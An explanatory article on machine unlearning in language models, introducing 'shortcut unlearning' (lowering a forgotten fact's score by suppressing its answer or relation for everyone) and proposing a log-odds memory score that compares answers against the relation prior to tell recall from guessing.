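# Shortcut unlearning in language models: removing a fact without suppressing its answer or its relation

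## What it means to forget one fact, and how a shortcut imitates it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose a chosen part of what it learned without changing the rest. The original motive was privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased, but erasing a record from a company's files does not change a model already trained on it. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) also lists copyright disputes, toxic replies and hidden backdoors among the reasons for unlearning.

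Early researchers aimed for exact unlearning, which produces a model indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the deleted data. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, are far too expensive to retrain fully for every request. Most methods therefore fine-tune the finished model, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) in a short extra round of training. The result is only approximate, so someone has to check what the fine-tuning did.

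*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, starts from the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. A model trained on the article may answer questions about this person correctly, and the person may want that to stop.

### The parts of a fact

Each fact considered here has a subject, a relation and an answer. In "Ana plays football", Ana is the subject, "plays" the relation and football the answer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) uses the same three-part form, usually called a triple, and gives each triple a confidence level based on the model's predictions.

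The confidence level matters because a language model doesn't store facts in a table. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the words "Ana plays". Some of the probability on "football" has nothing to do with Ana, because football is a common word and an especially common answer to what somebody plays. A model with no information about Ana will still give it a fair amount of probability. The relation prior is the set of probabilities a model gives to the possible answers when it has information about the relation but none about the subject. Whatever the name "Ana" adds to that prior is the link between subject and answer, which Ana wants removed.

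The forget set contains the facts that the model should lose, and the retain set contains the facts that it should keep. In TOFU, both sets come from 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each author, and Maini and colleagues fine-tuned models on all of them. The task is then to forget everything about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep what was learned about the others. Maini and colleagues left for later work what they call instance-level unlearning, which means removing one answer about a person and keeping the rest.

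### The never-taught standard

The usual standard of success is a model that behaves as if it had never been taught the fact. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, write this down as a distance. Let $\theta_u$ be the unlearned model and $\theta_r$ a model retrained on the retain set alone, and compare their predictions on $m$ test questions:

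$$d(\theta_u,\theta_r)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert \mathrm{Pred}(\theta_u,x_i)-\mathrm{Pred}(\theta_r,x_i)\rVert_2^2\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

Unlearning succeeds if the distance stays below some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The test questions can be about anything, so this standard has two requirements. On questions about Ana, the unlearned model should do as well as a model that has to guess, whose accuracy is usually above zero. On questions about Bruno, who also plays football but didn't request any removal, it should do exactly as well as before.

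TOFU has a statistical version of the first demand. For each forget-set question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right answer. They then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, to see whether these ratios look the same in the unlearned model and in a model that never saw the forget set. A high p-value counts as good forgetting. A model can fail the test by making the right answer far too unlikely as well as by remembering it. The smallest task has only 40 questions (20 for each of 2 authors), so a high p-value there may just mean that the test was too weak to find a difference.

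Because the authors are invented, training the never-taught model takes only one extra round of fine-tuning. For a fact that a model learned in its main training, building a never-taught model normally takes too much compute, so researchers have to estimate the guessing level from a comparison that needs less.

Some also object to the standard in principle. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then ran identical unlearning on all of them. The models diverged within a few steps. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by over 20% with the order of training, and the models were slowest to forget what they had learned last. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the gap grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps, so two models trained on the same data in different orders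 can't both end up near one retrained target. Their result applies to methods that train on the forget set alone, not to methods that also use retain data.

Another objection is that agreement in outputs can be shallow. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, show that an unlearned and a retrained model can make the same predictions from different internal features, and that a single further training step on the output layer can then make their predictions differ. They used eight methods to unlearn a fifth of an image classifier's training images, then trained a new output layer on photographs of flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% with the retrained model's features and between 75.5% and 89.7% with those of the unlearned models. Experiments on image classifiers can't settle whether facts in language models behave the same way.

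Despite both objections, the standard is still useful for measuring whether a model has forgotten one fact. Under it, scores should fall to guessing level for Ana and stay the same for Bruno, even if no method can guarantee a perfect match.

### Five ways to train a model to forget

Five methods come up repeatedly. Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is the recorded answer, $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives that answer, and $p_0$ is the same probability in the original model. $L_F$ and $L_R$ are the ordinary training losses on the forget set and the retain set. Each is the average of $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ over its set, which is low when the model gives the recorded answers high probability. Each method minimises the expression given for it.

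Gradient ascent turns normal training around:

$$-L_F(\theta)$$

Gradient ascent changes the weights to make the forget-set answers less likely. The loss it minimizes has no lower limit, so nothing in the loss stops the process. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and its answers turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

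Gradient difference adds a counterweight:

$$-L_F(\theta)+L_R(\theta)$$

It makes the forget-set answers less likely while it goes on training the model normally on the retain set.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is the repair that Zhang and colleagues propose for the collapse:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

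NPO lowers each forget-set answer's probability relative to its probability in the original model, and pushes less as that answer becomes less likely. Here $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over the forget set and $\beta$ sets how quickly the push fades. Compared with gradient ascent, NPO multiplies the push from each example by $2p_\theta^\beta/(p_\theta^\beta+p_0^\beta)$. This factor starts at 1 and, with $\beta=1$, drops to about 0.18 by the time the answer is a tenth as likely as it was. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the fading disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. People often add the retain loss $L_R$ to NPO.

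Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the inside of the model. The usual credit for it goes to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a work on removing knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the formula as

$$\mathbb{E}_{F}\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\rVert_2^2$$

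It moves the model's representation of forget-set text towards a random point while keeping the representation of retain-set text where it was. The representation $h_\theta(x)$ is the list of numbers that one chosen layer computes for the text, and $h_0(x)$ is the original model's version. The vector $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ is the distance along it, and $\alpha$ is the weight on keeping the retain-set representations unchanged. According to Huu-Tien and colleagues, the later layers then produce words with low confidence, and the answers are wrong or nonsensical.

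Refusal training swaps the answers:

$$L_R(\theta)+L_{\mathrm{idk}}(\theta)$$

This method trains the model to reply "I do not know" to the forget-set questions while training it normally on the retain set. $L_{\mathrm{idk}}$ is the ordinary loss on the forget-set questions with a refusal in place of the true answer. Maini and colleagues used a hundred different wordings of the refusal.

None of these expressions has a term for the link. The forget term in gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO gets smaller when "football" becomes less likely after "Ana plays", and it gets smaller by the same amount if "football" has become less likely after every name. Refusal training scores equally well on its forget questions if the model now declines all questions about sport. Only the retain set penalizes these shortcuts, and only to the extent that it contains the facts they damage. The model-editing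 method in *The WMDP Benchmark*, a forerunner of RMU, used general Wikipedia text as its retain set. It reduced accuracy on dangerous biology questions nearly to chance, but it also removed much of the model's ordinary knowledge of virology and computer security.

### Shortcut unlearning

*Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, February 2026) introduced the term "shortcut unlearning" for image classifiers. Its classifiers had learned to recognise waterbirds largely by the water behind them, and training them to forget the class "waterbird" mostly made them forget the background.

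By analogy, shortcut unlearning in a language model means lowering its score on the forget set by changing a cue that the forgotten facts share with other facts, such as the answer or the relation, instead of the link between subject and answer. The analogy is imperfect because Kwon and colleagues wanted to remove a whole class, so their method succeeds if the classifier never predicts "waterbird" again. A language model that forgets the fact about Ana must still be able to answer "football" for everybody else.

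Papers on related ideas use similar terms. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, study what they call association unlearning, where the shortcut is what the developer wants to remove, such as a classifier's reliance on the background. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) calls unlearning a shortcut when it leaves the knowledge in place and only suppresses its display, through neurons that learn to block it. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) similarly argues that, in models that handle both images and text, a refusal can conceal intact knowledge if the only test is whether the answer disappears.

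Hiding and shortcut unlearning can occur together, but they are different faults. A model could refuse to discuss only Ana, which would hide her link without changing any shared cue, so its answers about Bruno would be unaffected. In shortcut unlearning, the model also gets worse at answering questions about Bruno, which reveals the shortcut.

### False success and false failure

Both low and high scores on the forget set can therefore mislead, as the invented numbers below illustrate. Each number is the probability that a model gives to "football" after the person's name and "plays".

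| Model | Ana (to forget) | Bruno (to keep) | A stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Never taught about Ana | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Answer suppressed for everyone | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Link removed | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The third row shows a false success. "Football" has become unlikely for everyone, but the model still assigns it 25 times the probability for Ana that it does for a stranger. A developer who asks only about Ana sees 0.05 and reports that the fact is gone. Suppressing the relation looks much the same to that developer, because the model gets worse at naming the sport anyone plays, including Ana.

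Ana has been told that her data is gone, but the model still connects her with football. It only suppresses the word "football" in general, and later training unrelated to her may weaken that suppression. *Erase or Hide?* warns that after superficial unlearning, retraining on part of the forget set can bring back forgotten facts that were not in that part. Meanwhile, other users get wrong answers about Bruno, or no answers, even though the fact about Ana was never deleted. Zhang and colleagues saw a broad form of this in models trained to refuse, which tended to answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions as well.

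A false failure occurs when an evaluator misinterprets the case in the last row. The link between Ana and football has been removed, as intended. When asked what Ana plays, the model outputs the most likely sport, which happens to be football, so an evaluator who only marks answers right or wrong concludes that the fact was not removed.

A model can score above zero on questions about facts it never learned. In TOFU, Maini and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on the invented authors before training it on any text about them. It scored 0.36 on ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer, compared with 0.98 after fine-tuning. Much of that 0.36 probably comes from repeated names and stock phrasing, and a smaller share from lucky guesses, but either way an unlearned model shouldn't be expected to score zero. On the four-option questions of *The WMDP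 Benchmark*, a model that knows nothing would score about 25% by guessing. Zephyr-7B fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions after unlearning, so at most about four points of its remaining score need an explanation other than guessing.

*Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) aims to match the retrained model's ROUGE score on the forget set instead of getting the lowest score possible. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that the older methods overshot on TOFU's two larger tasks. They ended up well below the retrained model, and their answers were mostly nonsense.

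In a false failure, Ana is told that her data is still in the model when it isn't. The likely response is another round of unlearning, which can make things worse for her. If it pushes the model below guessing level, the model avoids "football" for Ana in particular, and anyone who compares its answers about her with its answers about a stranger can see that something was there. The extra round also harms other users through whatever else it damages in the model.

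Ana may reasonably object to the correct guess itself, since a stranger reading the model's answer can't tell a guess from a memory. More unlearning wouldn't help, because a model that had never heard of her would make the same guess. A rule that stops the model from answering questions about Ana would help, but it filters what the model says, so a developer who installs one shouldn't describe it to her as deletion.

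## Checking whether the model recalled the fact or guessed it

Before trying to remove a fact, a developer needs to check whether the model has learned it, since otherwise there is nothing to remove. A correct answer doesn't show that it has, because the model may have guessed.

Suppose a developer has a list of 100 athletes: 60 play football, 30 play tennis and 10 play golf. The model remembers nothing about any of them and always answers "football". It scores 60% on the whole list, which looks like moderate knowledge, and 100% on the footballers. If only footballers ask for removal, the model seems to know the entire forget set before unlearning. A perfect removal would leave that score at 100% and so would wrongly look like a failure.

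The score also depends on how the developer collects answers. Suppose the model gives the three sports probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for every athlete. Always taking the most likely answer gives the scores above. Sampling answers according to their probabilities gives about 60% on the footballers and 46% overall (0.60² + 0.30² + 0.10²). Neither set of scores is evidence that the model recalled an athlete's sport. Averaging the accuracy for each sport gives 33%, the same as naming one of the three sports at random, but this correction doesn't help when the forget set contains only footballers.

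### Three frequencies behind an answer

Three different counts in the training text can push a model towards "football" when the question is about Ana:

- The subject-answer frequency is how often "Ana" and "football" occur together.
- The relation-answer frequency is how often "football" completes a sentence about what somebody plays, whoever that person is.
- The answer frequency is how often the word "football" occurs at all.

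Only the subject-answer frequency involves Ana, and even that can mislead. If Ana plays tennis and her brother is a famous footballer, articles about the family will mention her name alongside "football" many times.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated how strongly co-occurrence counts in the training text affect a model's answers. They studied BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks in sentences, because they could search its training text. Retraining it with altered counts would have been too expensive, so they compared closely matched cases, such as the answer that appears most often with a subject and the one that appears next most often. For the smaller version of BERT, being the most frequent answer for the subject raised an answer's chance of being predicted by 18.54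 percentage points. Being the most frequent answer for that wording of the relation raised it by 12.42 points. The presence of the exact sentence in the training text raised it by only 2.95 points.

The 18.54 points don't measure factual memory. Elazar and colleagues deliberately included sentences with a different meaning, such as "is not the capital of", and a model that ignores the meaning will also complete those with the answer that usually appears with the subject. Their estimates also depend on an assumption they couldn't test, that no unmeasured factor affects both the counts and the predictions.

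Models favor frequent answers more for some relations than for others. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured the popularity of a person or place by the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages linked to it. When GPT-3.5 Turbo got a birthplace wrong, it tended to name one of a small group of well-known cities. Only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, and their median popularity was 186, against 75 for the true birthplaces. For films, 79% of its wrong answers were distinct, and the typical wrong director was less popular than the right one (5 against 21). Sports probably resemble birthplaces more than film directors, since a few common answers cover most people.

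Ni and colleagues used Wikipedia counts because they had no access to the models' training data. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a study of 31 models, uses a simpler substitute, the general frequency of the words in a name. Such substitutes can rank answers from common to rare, but the developer has to query a particular model to find the probability it assigns to "football" when it has no information about the person.

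### Estimating the relation prior

The simplest way to estimate the relation prior is to ask the question without the subject. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave BERT sentences with a blank on each side of a phrase like "was born in" and recorded its predictions for the second blank. For more than half of the relations, the overall pattern of these predictions correlated above 0.6 with the pattern when the subjects were present.

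Cao and colleagues also tested how much BERT's score depended on common answers. The large version of BERT scored 30.36% on LAMA, a standard set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions. They then built a second set with the same relations, in which each relation's answers occurred equally often, and the score fell to 16.47%. The five most common answers per relation covered only 7.78% of the new questions, but BERT's five most common predictions still covered 52.18% of them. Some of the drop may be because a set with evenly spread answers contains more obscure ones, which are harder to remember as well as to guess.

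Most current models generate text from left to right, so they can't use the words after a blank to fill it. A developer can instead use a placeholder, as in "This person plays", or an invented name, though both methods can fail.

The wording of the prompt changes the prior. On LAMA's questions about where people worked, Cao and colleagues found that the model answered 11.01% correctly when the prompt said "used to work in" and 40.25% when it said "was born in". The second phrase is about birthplace, but the model's most likely completions for it happen to match the answers in the set. The prompts with and without the subject should therefore use identical wording, and the developer should repeat the comparison with several wordings.

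A placeholder can also carry information that the name doesn't, as when "The athlete" replaces "Ana" in "Ana plays" and rules out the violin. The model may also assign much of the probability after "This person plays" to continuations such as "an important role". To avoid this, the developer can consider only answers that are valid for the relation, as Elazar and colleagues did, and then rescale their probabilities to add up to one, both with the subject and without it.

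Invented names keep the sentence natural, but a name can hint at the answer. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, noticed that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To measure the effect, they removed two kinds of question from LAMA. First they dropped questions where the answer was part of the subject's name, like "Apple Watch" and Apple, which made up 12% of the questions. Then they prompted BERT for the language, city or country in which each part of a person's name was common, and dropped the question if the right answer was among its top three predictions. This removed 58% of the questions about native language.

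The smaller BERT scored 29.2% on the original questions, 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both. Poerner and colleagues tested another version of BERT that received a list of numbers summarising the person's place in Wikipedia instead of their name. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, so the remaining questions weren't much harder for a model that wasn't given the names.

The same thing could happen with sports if a name suggests a country where one sport dominates. The best baseline for Ana is therefore a set of invented people whose names suggest the same nationality and sex as hers. A model that had never learned about Ana could still make inferences from her name, so those inferences count as guessing. The developer should check that no real athlete has one of the invented names and average the results over many names, because any single name can have odd associations.

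### A memory score

Once the relation prior is known, the developer can measure how much the subject adds to it. Let $p$ be the probability of the answer when the prompt names the subject, and $q$ its probability when the prompt doesn't, or when it names an invented person. The memory score is the difference in log-odds:

$$M=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Suppose naming a footballer raises the probability of "football" from 0.60 to 0.968. The odds go from 1.5 to about 30, a factor of 20, so $M$ is about 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20). For a golfer, the probability of "golf" rises from 0.10 to 0.69. The odds go from 0.11 to 2.2, also a factor of 20, so $M$ is again about 3.0.

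Simpler measures would give these two athletes different scores. Subtracting the probabilities gives 0.37 for the footballer and 0.59 for the golfer, and dividing them gives 1.6 and 6.9. The footballer's ratio couldn't exceed 1.67 even with perfect recall, because a probability can't exceed one, whereas log-odds have no upper limit.

They also match the way a model turns its calculations into probabilities. The model computes a raw number $z_k$, called a logit, for each possible answer $k$, and the probability of an answer is proportional to $e^{z_k}$. The odds of answer $y$ are therefore

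$$\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{k\ne y}e^{z_k}}$$

If the subject's name adds $m$ to the logit of "football" and leaves the other logits unchanged, it multiplies the odds of "football" by $e^m$. The memory score is then exactly $m$, however common football is. If the name also lowers the logit of "tennis", the score includes that effect too.

For the model that always says "football", $M$ is zero for all 100 athletes. A model can also have a positive score and still get the answer wrong. For example, if naming a golfer raises the probability of "golf" from 0.10 to 0.40 while "football" stays slightly ahead, $M$ is about 1.8. In the earlier table of invented numbers, the original model scores 3.35 for Ana and football, the model that suppresses "football" for everyone still scores 3.27, and the model without the link scores zero.

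The score is unstable near the extremes, where a change in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3. To see how much of a score could be noise, a developer can calculate $M$ for a second batch of invented people, using the first batch as the baseline. These scores should scatter around zero, and a real athlete's score should be well above them. If the developer picks a cutoff that 5% of the invented people exceed, about 3 of 60 footballers the model doesn't know will pass by chance.

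### How recall and guessing combine inside a model

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found evidence that some models really do add memory to a prior. They gave Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, prompts such as "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of" and calculated how much each part of the model directly added to the logit of each possible answer. Four kinds of component contributed:

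- Subject heads read the name and raise things associated with it, such as basketball and the NBA. (A head is a component that copies information from earlier words.)
- Relation heads read "plays the sport of" and raise many sports, whoever the subject is.
- Mixed heads do some of both.
- MLP layers, the model's other main building blocks, also raise many sports without favouring the right one.

The model answers "basketball" because every group of components contributes to that answer. Most of the components couldn't produce the right answer alone. The evidence comes from a small set of handwritten prompts where the model already ranked the right answer in its top ten. Chughtai and colleagues also report early signs that the relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so memory and prior may not separate as clearly there.

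Their work also shows that $M$ can be misleading, because some subject heads raise "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", where it can't be the answer. A high score might therefore mean only that the model associates Ana with football in general. To check, the developer can use a sentence with a different meaning, such as "Ana has never played", and see whether the heads raise "football" just as much.

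Associations with the subject can also favour a wrong answer. In Llama-3-8B, these errors occur mainly for popular subjects, according to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). The developer should therefore calculate $M$ for the other sports too. If tennis scores higher than football for a famous footballer, the model has learned something about her, but probably not her sport.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tried to sort individual predictions by their source. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, had answered correctly and that earlier researchers had therefore used to study its memory. They judged that 510 of these answers probably relied on heuristics, meaning cues such as a person's name or the wording of the prompt. They also judged 365 of the facts too obscure for the model to have memorised.

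They then built cleaner test sets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. A prediction counted as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question. The heuristics group contained confident predictions about invented people that a filter could explain by a cue. To count as exact recall, a prediction had to be confident, correct, about a well-known subject and free of any detected cue. For GPT-2 XL, only 191 facts qualified as exact recall, while the heuristics group had 8,352 combinations of prompt and prediction. A model can therefore give the same answer to many rewordings of a question and still be guessing.

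The groups also differed inside the models. Saynova and colleagues scrambled the subject and then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought the prediction back. Exact recall depended heavily on the middle MLP layers at the last word of the subject's name, but heuristics and guesses didn't. However, a mixture with only one-third exact recall produced nearly the same average result as exact recall alone, so a researcher looking for where facts are stored could easily miss the guesses. Saynova and colleagues also acknowledge that the filters they used to separate the groups let some questionable cases through.

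### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models know far more than BERT and GPT-2, which earlier studies examined. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete it when shown the preceding text from the article. They counted it as known if the model correctly answered four questions, two of which asked for the subject instead of the answer. The frontier models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they didn't write out their reasoning before answering. Someone compiling a forget set therefore can't conclude from one wrong answer that the fact is missing.

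Calderon and colleagues took two precautions against guessing. They turned reasoning off when testing whether a model had encoded a fact, because a model can reason its way to a plausible answer from other facts. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro select only facts whose answers would be hard to guess. This matters because their test required more than half of eight sampled responses to be right. A model that knew nothing about a footballer, but gave "football" a probability of 0.60, would pass on a single question about 59% of the time. Gemini's judgment that an answer is hard to guess is still weaker evidence than a measurement of how likely the tested model is to give that answer without knowing the fact.

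Newer models still favor popular answers, though less than some published figures suggest. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested models on four-option questions with wrong options that were more popular than the right answer. Compared with randomly chosen wrong options, these lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.8% to 55.4%. Llama-3-8B's accuracy didn't fall (44.9% with random options and 45.5% with popular ones), perhaps because some of the famous options were easy to rule out. Abdallah and colleagues also report that five models chose a more popular option in 99.8% of their errors, but every wrong option in that test was more popular by design.

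They correct for popularity by dividing each option's probability by an estimated prior, which is similar to subtracting log-odds. They estimate this prior from Wikipedia page views rather than from prompts without a subject. Both this correction and $M$ need the model's probabilities, which most companies don't provide for their closed models. A developer can estimate them from repeated samples, but eight samples give only a rough estimate. A model with a 0.60 chance of saying "football" will say it all eight times in about 2% of cases, and one with a 0.968 chance will do so in about 77%.

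### When the forget set doesn't match the model's knowledge

A person who asks for removal can list facts about herself but can't see which of them the model has learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested what happens when the list is wrong. They chose 20 of TOFU's invented authors and divided 15 questions about each into three groups of five. The model had learned two of the groups, but the removal request covered only one of these. The last group was in some requests although the model had never learned it. Kim and colleagues then applied gradient ascent and measured the average probability of the correct answers. After 48 steps, the results were:

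| Forget set | Learned and requested | Learned but not requested | Other invented authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Learned facts only | 0.327 | 0.637 | 0.669 |
| Learned and never-learned facts | 0.350 | 0.403 | 0.435 |

When the unlearning request left out some of the facts the model had learned about a person, those facts faded only about as much as facts about unrelated authors. When the request included facts the model had never learned, the requested facts faded to a similar level as before, but the model's knowledge of other authors suffered much more damage.

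Kim and colleagues explain the damage with gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. For a small step of size $\eta$, unlearning a forget set $F$ changes the loss on another set $D$ by approximately

$$\Delta L_D\approx\eta\,\langle g_F,g_D\rangle$$

where $g_F$ and $g_D$ are the gradients of the loss on each set. The inner product is large when the two gradients point the same way. The gradients for never-learned facts overlapped with those for the retain set far more than the gradients for learned facts did. With no stored link to weaken, the update lowered the answers' probability by changing things that other facts also rely on. Kim and colleagues did this analysis with gradient ascent, so methods that also train on a retain set may do less damage.

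Their remedy, CONFS, prompts the model for information about a person, splits the reply into separate facts and uses follow-up questions to find more. It then samples several answers to each question, drops the facts for which the answers contradict each other and uses the rest as the forget set. After Kim and colleagues ran gradient ascent on TOFU with this set, the probability of correct answers about other authors was 0.621, compared with 0.331 with the benchmark's own forget set. The model also forgot slightly less, with the target facts at a probability of 0.372 instead of 0.303.

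However, Kim and colleagues found that 54% of the facts in the CONFS forget set were ones the model had never learned. Two other ways of building a forget set from the model's replies did worse, at 68% and 91%. This may be partly because consistency is a weak test of memory, as Saynova and colleagues showed with invented people. Kim and colleagues deliberately keep consistent but false answers in the forget set because the model will repeat them to users. That is a fair reason to stop the model from giving those answers, but a weaker reason to unlearn them, since they also found that training on facts the model never learned damages it.

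Comparing each answer with the relation prior would catch many of these cases. The model that always outputs "football" would pass the consistency check for all 100 athletes, including the 40 who play tennis or golf. CONFS would then put all of those answers in the forget set. Their memory scores are all zero, so a developer who checked $M$ first would leave them out.

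## How a forgetting loss comes to act on the answer or the relation

The memory score compares a model's answer about a named person with its answer when it has no information about the person. Forgetting losses don't make this comparison. The gradient ascent loss, for example, depends only on how likely "football" is after "Ana plays", and training can lower that probability in several ways that aren't specific to Ana.

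### Three terms in an answer's score

Suppose the logit of an answer, the raw number behind its probability, is a sum of three terms. For subject $s$, relation $r$ and answer $a$:

$$z(s,r,a)=m(s,r,a)+g(r,a)+b(a)$$

- The subject-specific term $m$ is what Ana's name adds to "football" when the question is what she plays.
- The relation term $g$ is what the word "plays" adds to "football", whoever the subject is.
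- The answer term $b$ is the model's general tendency to output "football" in any sentence.

The relation prior comes from $g$ and $b$ together, and the memory score estimates $m$.

The formula is a simplification. Chughtai and colleagues found that the parts of Pythia-2.8B add separately to an answer's logit, much as the formula assumes, but some of those parts respond to the subject and the relation at once. No real model stores its general tendency to say "football" in a single adjustable number. The formula is still useful because it predicts exactly how each kind of change would affect the answers about other people.

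Lowering any of the three terms by 3.0 lowers Ana's logit for "football" by 3.0, so each change has the same effect on the forget loss. The changes differ in how they affect the 100 athletes from the earlier example. With no information about a person, the model assigns football, tennis and golf probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. For each athlete whose sport it has learned, a subject-specific term adds 3.0 to the logit for the correct sport. The table gives the probability of the correct answer, except for the unknown athlete, where it gives the probability of "football".

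| Person | Before unlearning | Ana's own term lowered by 3.0 | "Football" lowered by 3.0 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (football, to forget) | 0.968 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bruno (football, to keep) | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.60 |
| An unknown athlete | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| A tennis player | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| A golfer | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Both changes bring Ana to exactly the guessing level. The two models also give her the same probabilities for tennis (0.30) and golf (0.10), so asking what Ana plays can't distinguish them, even if the developer asks repeatedly. The memory score distinguishes them because it falls to zero when her own term is removed but stays at 3.0 after the shortcut, which lowers the baseline along with her answer.

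The tennis player's score improves because probabilities must add up to one. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that when training lowers the probability of one answer, that probability moves to other answers. Here, some of the probability that leaves "football" goes to "tennis", the correct answer.

A retain set without footballers therefore makes the shortcut look better than real removal. On the list's 30 tennis players and 10 golfers, the average retain loss is 0.175 before unlearning. It stays at 0.175 if only Ana's term changes, but falls to 0.054 if "football" becomes less likely for everyone. Gradient difference, which adds the retain loss to the forgetting term, would therefore favour the shortcut. Adding footballers to the retain set would offset this drop, since Bruno's loss rises by 0.48, but the developer would have to add 11 to those 40 people before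 the shortcut raised the total retain loss. The drop is this large only because the model was initially uncertain about the tennis players and golfers. If it already answered nearly all of them correctly, the loss could fall only slightly.

### What one training step changes

The formula shows that a shortcut would lower the forget score, but not that training will take it. That depends on the gradient. For a question with recorded answer $y$, the loss $-\log p_y$ changes with the logit of each answer $k$ as follows:

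$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

The last symbol is one for the recorded answer and zero for all others. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes this gradient as a force equal to the gap between the current probability and the target. Gradient ascent moves in the direction of the gradient, so it lowers "football" in proportion to $1-p$ and raises each other answer in proportion to that answer's probability. In the first step for Ana, the downward push on "football" is 0.032, and the upward pushes on "tennis" and "golf" are 0.024 and 0.008.

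The push gets stronger as the answer gets less likely. It is 0.40 when the probability of "football" has fallen to 0.60, and 0.95 when the probability has fallen to 0.05. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) attributes most of gradient ascent's excessive forgetting to this inverse relationship between the push and the model's confidence. The paper also found that the harm to data outside the forget set matched the effect on the forget set in both size and trend.

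The logit is the sum of three terms, so the forgetting loss has the same gradient with respect to each. If each term were a separate parameter and Ana's fact were the only one to forget, gradient ascent would lower all three equally, and only a third of the drop in her logit would come from her own link.

With more footballers in the forget set, the link's share shrinks. Suppose there are $n$ of them and the loss is their average. Each person's own term then receives a push from one example in $n$, while every example pushes on the relation and answer terms for "football". The person's own term supplies only

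$$\frac{1}{2n+1}$$

of the drop. That is a third for one footballer and less than 1% for 60. A forget set dominated by one answer makes the shortcut easier because every example in it contributes to the same shared change.

The shared terms still change when the forget set mixes answers. If all 100 athletes are in the forget set, the first step makes "football" more likely for everyone, because the examples about tennis players and golfers raise its likelihood by more than the examples about footballers lower it.

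A forget set with many answers to one relation, such as which sport a person plays, has its own shortcut. Training can make every sport less likely than refusals, unrelated words and nonsense, which lowers the score on every question about what somebody plays. This works only because the model has those other outputs. If sports were the only possible outputs, lowering all their logits by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged.

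The type of wrong answer hints at which term has changed. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) steers a model's internal states away from a memorized answer while the model is running. The model's wrong answers were still plausible. In one, it said that the mother was a florist and the father a chef, when the father was the florist. A reply like that suggests that the relation still works, but it doesn't show whether the link is gone or the right answer has become less likely for everybody.

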